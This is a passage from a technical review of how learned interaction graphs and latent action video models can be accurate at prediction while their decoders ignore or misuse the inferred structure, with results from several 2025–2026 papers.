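
Whether the other agents' forecasts should stay the same after an edit depends on who follows whom. In the walking-speed example from the previous section, Ann follows Ben, while Ben and Cara follow each other. If a researcher moves Ann's weight from Ben to Cara, Ann's speed after two steps becomes 1.55 instead of 1.35, and nobody else changes, because nobody follows Ann. If the researcher instead makes Ben follow Ann, Ben's speed changes in the first step. After two steps, Ann's speed is 1.10 instead of 1.35 and Cara's is 1.35 instead of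 1.60, because both follow Ben. All three changes are correct. The first step gives the cleanest check, because only the edited agent should respond by then.

To test whether the edited forecasts looked sensible, Sun and colleagues showed them to 20 people. In each of three trials, a participant saw IMMA's forecast and the RFM baseline's, unlabeled and in random order, and chose the more reasonable one. Participants chose IMMA's in 46 of the 60 trials (76.67%).

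This is weak evidence. The 60 judgements cover only three pairs of forecasts, which the researchers had picked for a figure in the paper. The total would be the same if all 20 people had preferred IMMA in two trials and only 6 had in the third. A forecast can also look reasonable without matching what the agent would have done. Because the crowd is simulated, the researchers could have changed the leader, rerun the simulation and measured how far each model's forecast was from the result, but they don't report doing so.

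Edited and shuffled graphs share a further problem. During training, the decoder only receives graphs that the encoder computed from the same past. If Ann has walked towards Ben for 24 steps, the encoder will nearly always give Ben a large weight, so a graph in which she follows Cara contradicts her path. Every assignment of leaders may occur somewhere in the training data, but rarely with this past, so the forecast is an extrapolation. Strange turns after an edit could mean that the model handles unfamiliar combinations badly, even if it uses its graph correctly on ordinary data. Swapping graphs between recordings with similar pasts would reduce the problem, and training on simulations in which leaders change midway would address it more fully.

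### Why a graph the decoder needs can be false

If a model passes both kinds of test, its decoder depends on the graph, but the graph may still not match the real influences. Webb and colleagues' particle models relied on edges that stored a copy of the trajectories. Such a model would fail badly with shuffled graphs, even though its own graph was no more accurate than a guess.

Different graphs can also explain the same data. According to *GraIP*, the number of pathways that could produce the same observations grows combinatorially with graph size. The benchmark's baselines recovered its gene-regulation graphs much less well than its particle graphs. The gene-regulation graphs are about 20 times larger and come with 150 times fewer training examples.

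False edges can improve forecasts when the recordings are too coarse. In the example above, Cara affects Ann through Ben in two steps. If a model is given only every second step and makes one update per observation, it needs a direct edge from Cara to Ann to predict this effect. *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from IMMA's) introduces NOGI, a model designed to avoid such false edges. NOGI uses the graph to compute each node's rate of change at every moment, then integrates over the gap between observations, so that indirect effects build up along the true edges.

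The tests of NOGI used networks of 100 nodes and scored graphs by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every true edge ranks above every false one. On springs with all observations available, NOGI and a version that makes one update per observation both scored 1.00. With only every 50th observation, NOGI scored 0.95 and the one-update version 0.85. At moderate noise levels, neither NOGI nor the two other methods tested could recover the graph of a network of oscillators.

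Sun, Yang and colleagues also compared forecasters on a simulated gene network. MTGNN, a general forecaster that learns a graph to use in its predictions, had the lowest root mean squared error, 0.0027. Its AUROC, the probability that a random true edge gets a higher weight than a random false one, was 0.50, the same as guessing. NOGI had a higher error, 0.0036, but an AUROC of 1.00. They conclude that "prediction accuracy alone does not guarantee a correct graph".

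Replacing the learned weights in NOGI's decoder with the true graph raised the root mean squared error on all four simulated systems, and on the gene network the error nearly tripled to 0.0105. One possible reason is that learned weights can take any non-negative value and so compensate for errors in the message network, while the true graph contains only zeros and ones.

NOGI had the best or joint best graph score in 30 of 32 comparisons, but it learns one graph for the whole dataset. That suits a gene network, but it doesn't show who is leading whom in a particular recording. NRI and IMMA are designed to infer that, and Sun, Yang and colleagues attribute NRI's low scores in their tests to this mismatch.

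### Agents outside the recording

If Ann and Ben both follow someone who is off camera, their paths are similar, and an edge between them may improve the forecast of both even though neither influences the other. *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents* measured how much unseen agents distort an inferred graph by simulating five visible particles joined by springs to between one and five hidden ones. NRI, trained only on the visible particles, correctly inferred 89.7% of the edges between them with one hidden particle and 68.8% with five.

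The paper's own method, SIHA, estimates the hidden trajectories so that an NRI model trained on complete recordings can infer the graph. It then uses that graph to improve the estimate, and repeats this five times. Accuracy for edges between visible particles was 99.7% with one hidden particle and 93.1% with five. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first estimate, which alone reached 93.0% with five hidden particles. Accuracy for edges between two hidden particles was only 57.0%.

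On charged particles, the better forecast again came with the worse graph. With five hidden particles, plain NRI had a slightly lower forecast error than SIHA for the visible ones (3.3 × 10⁻³ against 3.6 × 10⁻³), but only 59.0% of its edges were right, compared with 66.6% for SIHA.

SIHA also needs complete trajectories during training, including those of the agents that will later be hidden. Training the first-guess model only on how well it predicted the visible particles reduced accuracy to 50% with four or five hidden ones. The problem remains open for agents that are never observed, even during training.

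### Simpler decoders

*Interpretable Relational Inference with LLM-Guided Symbolic Dynamics Modeling* attributes false edges partly to the decoder. A large neural network is flexible enough to fit the data with wrong edges, while a short equation is much less flexible. The paper's model, COSINE, therefore replaces the message and update networks with weighted sums of simple terms, such as xⱼ − xᵢ or sin(xⱼ − xᵢ). A penalty pushes most of the weights towards zero. After each round of training, a large language model proposes terms to add or remove, and COSINE keeps the change only if it lowers the prediction loss on validation data.

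On 50 oscillators linked by a network with a few highly connected nodes, COSINE had an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 69.7% for NRI, whose results varied by about 18 points between runs. On a network of mostly local links, COSINE scored 100% and NRI was at chance. NRI narrowly beat COSINE in one of the 18 settings. COSINE trains on one-step predictions with teacher forcing, which Kipf and colleagues avoided because it lets a decoder ignore its edges. The short equations probably help. Learning a single graph for all recordings, as NOGI does, probably also helps, because even a small improvement per step adds up over the whole dataset.

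COSINE recovered the graph of a gene-regulation model almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.6%, without finding the correct equation. Each neighbour's true contribution is xⱼ / (1 + xⱼ), but COSINE's three largest message terms were (xⱼ − xᵢ)², |xⱼ − xᵢ| and xᵢxⱼ. The paper lists this among its limitations, since several terms can fit finite, noisy data almost equally well. The results also depend on the language model. With two 8-billion-parameter models, AUROC on the same gene system was close to chance, at 53% and 54%.

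For real data, the true graph is usually unknown. The paper applied COSINE to COVID-19 records from four US states and inferred dense transmission graphs for Arizona and Connecticut and sparse ones for Illinois and Michigan. It attributes the difference to mobility and to the contrast between cities and rural areas. That explanation is plausible, but nobody knows the actual transmission graphs, and a good fit to the case numbers doesn't show that the inferred ones are correct.

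## Video models that ignore the action they are given

The forecasters in the last three sections predict positions. A latent action model predicts video, and its latent variable stands for the action that changes the scene. Most recordings of people and robots don't include the commands behind the motion, so the model has to infer them. It uses two networks:

z = IDM(x₀, x₁)

x̂₁ = FDM(x₀, z)

The inverse dynamics model (IDM) compares an earlier frame x₀ with a later frame x₁ and outputs a latent action z that accounts for the difference. The forward dynamics model (FDM) reconstructs x₁ from x₀ and z. The IDM is therefore an encoder, the FDM is a decoder, and x₀ is the context. Researchers use latent actions to pretrain robots on unlabelled video and to control world models, networks that predict what an action will do.

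Unlike IMMA's encoder, the IDM receives future frames, so z can give the decoder much information that the context lacks. *CLAW* (Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. The latent can become a copy of the next frame, so the predictions are accurate but the model learns nothing about actions. It can also become uninformative, so the FDM predicts from the first frame alone.

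### One video model in both roles

Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Native Latent Action Models*, built their model, Native LAM, from Kairos 3.1, a video generator with about 4 billion parameters that had already learned from robot and human video. Kairos is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into video over several steps. In training, it receives a mixture of a clean video v and noise ε,

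v_τ = (1 − τ) · v + τ · ε

and learns to predict ε − v. At τ = 0 the input is the clean video, and at τ = 1 it is pure noise.

Native LAM uses this network as both IDM and FDM. As the IDM, it reads a clean clip and a few extra learned tokens called dynamics registers. The registers can read the network's internal states for the video, but the video tokens can't read the registers. A small new network converts the registers into the latent action, which consists of 32 vectors of 128 numbers each. The latent action therefore has 4,096 numbers, while the tokens that Kairos processes for the same clip have about 8.8 million.

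When it acts as the forward dynamics model (FDM), the same network regenerates the clip from the first frame, the noised future and the latent action z. Another small new network, the adapter, feeds in z. The FDM gets no text instruction, so Li, Qiao and colleagues argue that z must carry all the information about how the scene unfolds.

Kairos can generate a plausible future from the first frame alone because its earlier training included many similar scenes. When the researchers trained Native LAM directly on such video, the FDM learned to ignore z. They call this posterior collapse, but "latent bypass" is more exact because the objective has no prior for z to collapse to.

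The FDM can get information about what happened in a particular clip only through the registers, yet it did not use them. Making the registers the only route ensures that any such information passes through them, but the decoder may still ignore it. Agent-centric embeddings have the same limitation.

### Why a new pathway loses to a pretrained one

A plausible future usually differs from the recorded one, so an FDM that used z well would have a lower loss. The bypass is therefore a suboptimal solution where training gets stuck, as with the lagging encoder in the sentence models.

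A toy model shows how this happens. Let the motion s be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the IDM output z = u·s + n, where n is random variation with variance 1 and u measures how much z reveals about the motion. The FDM predicts w·z, so w is the strength of the new pathway. Its average squared error is

1 − 2wu + w²(u² + 1)

A randomly initialized IDM provides almost no information, so suppose u = 0.01. If w is 0.5, the error is 1.24, which is worse than the error of 1 from ignoring z. The best w is about 0.01, and it lowers the error by only 0.0001. Training therefore first shrinks w. As w shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01, the gradient that improves the IDM, 2w(1 − wu), falls from about 1 to 0.02, so the IDM learns 50 times more slowly, and at w = 0 it would not learn at all.

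Li, Qiao and colleagues describe the same process in Native LAM. Kairos starts with weights that already predict well, while the registers and the small networks around them start from random weights. Training suppresses the adapter, so almost no gradient reaches the registers.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving Latent Action World Models*, tested whether pretraining is responsible. Their IDM chooses each latent action from a list of learned codes, so they tracked how many codes it used. When they trained a new IDM together with OpenSora, a pretrained video generator, the share of codes in use rose briefly and then fell to zero, with nearly every transition assigned to a single code. This did not happen when they randomly initialized both the IDM and the generator.

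Starting from an IDM that had already learned useful codes did not solve the problem. The codes quickly deteriorated, then recovered too slowly to be practical. The layers that feed the action into the generator were probably still untrained in that run, so the generator could not use the codes at first.

They froze the generator for the first 8,000 steps while the IDM and the layers that feed it into the generator learned. They then trained everything together, and the generator kept using the codes. The extra encoder updates used by He and colleagues similarly gave the encoders in sentence models time to catch up. In planning tests on five simulated tabletop tasks, the jointly trained model succeeded in 21.2% of attempts, compared with 7.7% for a model that learned its latent actions first and then trained the generator on them.

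### Two futures for the same first frame

Li, Qiao and colleagues changed the training data instead. For each clip they make a second one from the same footage, with the same first frame but different motion, and call the two a counterfactual pair. The second clip may hold the first frame throughout, pause midway, change speed, or play backwards. The IDM reads each clip separately. The FDM then regenerates both from the same first frame, with the same noise ε and noise level τ.

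At τ = 1 the cost of ignoring z is easy to calculate. The FDM's inputs for the two clips are then identical except for the latent action, but it should output ε − v for one and ε − v′ for the other. An FDM that ignores z has to give the same output for both. The best it can do is the midpoint, which leaves a combined squared error of

½ ‖v − v′‖²

If the second clip is a still image, this error is half the squared size of all the motion in the first. Pretraining cannot remove it, because the first frame no longer determines the future. Even if the first frame had determined the future completely before, a choice between two equally likely clips would make z provide log 2 nats of information.

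However, the second clip in each pair usually replays the same movement with different timing, so encoding only whether and when the arm moves in z is enough to distinguish them. Training z to encode where the arm goes still depends on the ordinary reconstruction loss.

The published comparison shows this intermediate stage, using a clip of a robot's left arm grasping a tissue and a still version of the same clip. After 2,000 steps without pairs, the FDM sent the arm to a nearby cup whichever latent action it received. After 2,000 steps with pairs, the still clip's latent produced a still video, but the moving clip's latent again sent the arm to the cup. After 13,000 steps with pairs, the arm ended in the right position in both videos.

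This is one visual example, with no measurement of how often the model bypasses z. Shuffling the latent actions between clips, as one can do with graphs, would give a rate for each model. Li, Qiao and colleagues also show no run without pairs at 13,000 steps, so such a model might have learned to use z, only more slowly. Their replays from new first frames do suggest that the finished model depends on z. When they blended the latents of a still clip and a moving one, the arm travelled part of the way, and travelled further as the moving clip's share grew.

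Native LAM also did well on LARY, a benchmark that tests how easily a simple classifier or regression can recover actions from frozen latents. It averaged 71.8% classification accuracy and an error of 0.25 in predicting robot movements, compared with 70.8% and 0.37 for the best earlier latent action model tested. These scores don't isolate the effect of the pairs, because the comparison includes no Native LAM trained without them. LARY also tests only the IDM's output, and an FDM could ignore a latent that scores well.

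### Other shortcuts, and a model that avoids the bypass

At noise levels below 1, the pairs don't fully close the shortcut, because the noised futures of the two clips also differ. Suppose the direction of an arm's movement shifts 100 of the numbers that represent a video by +1 or −1. An ideal decoder could read the direction from the noised numbers with almost no errors at τ = 0.5, but it would be wrong 13% of the time at τ = 0.9 and 42% of the time at τ = 0.98. It needs z to determine the direction only when the numbers are nearly pure noise.

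Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Prior, Two Dynamics*, found the same pattern in experiments. They also start the IDM and FDM from one pretrained video generator, but adapt a separate copy for each role. Low noise in the FDM gave poor latent actions. In videos of a moving camera, a noise level of 0.98 gave the best latent actions, while pure noise was not always best. Training only at high noise made the camera's path in generated first-person videos less accurate than training on mixed levels (an error of 2.42 against 1.94).

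With teacher forcing, a forward dynamics model (FDM) sees the true previous frame and can mostly copy it. Jiang and colleagues also removed this shortcut by having their FDM predict all the future frames jointly from the first one, which made the latent actions much easier to decode into real controls.

A bypass can be avoided without pairs. *DreamX* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a design much like Native LAM's. Learned tokens read the internal states of a pretrained generator, which then reconstructs the video from the first frame and those tokens, without text. To test whether the generator used the tokens, the researchers replaced them with zeros in eight high-motion clips, using two random seeds for each. Motion fell to 46% of its original level on average, while the still parts of the picture changed little.

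The decoder in DreamX clearly depends on its latent, although it still produced nearly half of the motion when the latent was replaced with zeros. The decoder may never have been trained on zeros, so some of the drop could come from the unfamiliar input. A smaller change, random noise as large as the latent's normal variation, left 95% of the motion but altered its course by about half a pixel per frame.

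DreamX may escape the bypass because Kim and colleagues froze the pretrained weights and trained only small additions to them, which leaves the generator less freedom to improve its predictions without z. They also trained for 78,000 steps, six times as many as Native LAM. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so the reason remains a guess. Action labels probably don't explain why DreamX uses z, since training without them raised the average LARY error only from 0.23 to 0.24.

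### Latents that carry too much

The loss of the forward dynamics model (FDM) counts errors in every pixel, and z is the FDM's only source of information about which future occurred. Training therefore rewards the inverse dynamics model (IDM) for storing in z anything that helps redraw the next frame, including lighting, camera shake and people in the background. The decoder uses a latent like this, but the latent doesn't represent an action.

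Most latent action models limit how much z can hold. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (Garrido, Nagarajan et al., 2026) compared three such limits on varied online videos. Two of them, a penalty on non-zero entries and a VAE-style KL term with noise, could set the prediction error anywhere between that of an unrestricted latent and that of no latent. The third, choosing z from a fixed list, gave an error close to that of no latent and failed to capture a man walking into the scene. Tightening a limit therefore replaces a latent that holds too much with one that holds too little, and at a high KL weight the latent becomes pure noise.

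Ayalew and colleagues penalize leakage directly. Their model also predicts the future from z alone. Training reverses the gradient from this prediction before it reaches the IDM, so the IDM learns to make the prediction fail. The penalty's weight starts near zero, so that the FDM first learns to depend on z, and reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training. In Crafter, a survival game, a policy trained on the resulting latent actions collected 4.5 pieces of wood on average, against 3.0 for the best competing model.

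A latent that predicts actions well can still carry unwanted information. Jiang and colleagues tried V-JEPA2, a video network that learns by predicting missing parts of its own representations, as the IDM. A simple classifier recovered the real camera controls from its latents slightly more often than from those of their usual IDM (88.6% against 88.0% in first-person videos). But a linear regression could predict the average colours of the source video from V-JEPA2's latents, with an R² between 0.51 and 0.82. When the researchers applied an action to a new scene, some of the source video's appearance was transferred too.

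Moving backgrounds cause a similar problem. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result that linear latent action models behave like principal component analysis on the change between frames. These models store whatever varies most, and a video playing behind a robot can vary far more than the robot. The paper's model, MaskLAM, uses a segmentation network to find the robot's pixels and computes the loss only on them. The IDM and FDM still see the whole picture, but storing the background no longer lowers the loss.

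The tests used simulated robots with background videos, and one of the two test suites also had camera movement and changing colours. The table compares MaskLAM with LAPO, the model it modifies, and with a model that also trains on true action labels. The error is for a linear prediction of the true actions from z, where 0 is perfect. The last two columns are relative to an expert.

| Model | Control Suite, error without distractors | Control Suite, error with distractors | Meta-World, error with distractors | Control Suite, return with distractors | Meta-World, success with distractors |
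|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 8% | 64% |
| MaskLAM | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 36% | 83% |
| Trained with action labels | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 57% | 78% |

Distractors barely affected MaskLAM's latents on the Control Suite, but policies built on those latents still performed much worse than policies trained with labels. Removing the masked loss more than doubled the error, so most of the improvement comes from the mask. The masks need not be precise, since MaskLAM still had a lower error than the other label-free models with masks grown or shrunk by up to three pixels. The method assumes that the agent's motion and the distractions occupy different pixels, and the tests used only artificial distractors.

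In *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how such latents affect video generation in DreamDojo, a world model trained on latent actions from human video and then adapted to robot commands. Given two identical frames, DreamDojo's IDM should output roughly zero, but its median response was 0.53, measured relative to its response to ordinary motion. Shifting the image slightly, as a small camera movement would, produced a response of about the same size.

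CD-LAM retrains the IDM with three changes. It weights errors on the body and handled objects more heavily than errors in the background. It also adds a loss that pulls together the latents of similar actions, such as pouring in two different kitchens, and another that pushes the latent for identical frames towards zero. The response to identical frames fell to 0.04, and the response to shifted images fell by a factor of 3.6 to 8.3.

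They then measured whether the generated video followed the action. They tracked points on the moving body and objects and scored the distance in pixels between the points' paths in the generated and reference videos, so a lower score is better. The table shows results for generators with 2 and 14 billion parameters.

| Action given to the generator | DreamDojo, 2B | CD-LAM, 2B | DreamDojo, 14B | CD-LAM, 14B |
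|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent action from the same video | 34.0 | 19.6 | 40.3 | 29.9 |
| Robot commands from the same video | 12.6 | 8.2 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| Robot commands set to zero | 10.7 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 2.2 |
| Robot commands from another video | 24.4 | 22.6 | 24.8 | 21.1 |

DreamDojo kept the robot moving when the commands were zero, so part of the motion came from the starting picture and the model's training. Removing scenery from the latent actions cut this motion by half in the smaller model and by three quarters in the larger one. The two failures are therefore connected, because a generator is less likely to follow an action signal that also contains scenery. The improvement was much smaller when the commands came from another video, which is the harder test of whether the generator follows them.

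The cleanest latent did not always give the best control. When Wei and colleagues removed the losses that calibrate the latent space, including the one for identical frames, the response to horizontal camera shifts rose from 0.13 to 0.64, but the error in following actions fell from 17.2 to 16.1 pixels. PSNR, a standard measure of image quality based on how closely the pixels match, explained only 14% of the variation in how well individual videos followed their actions.
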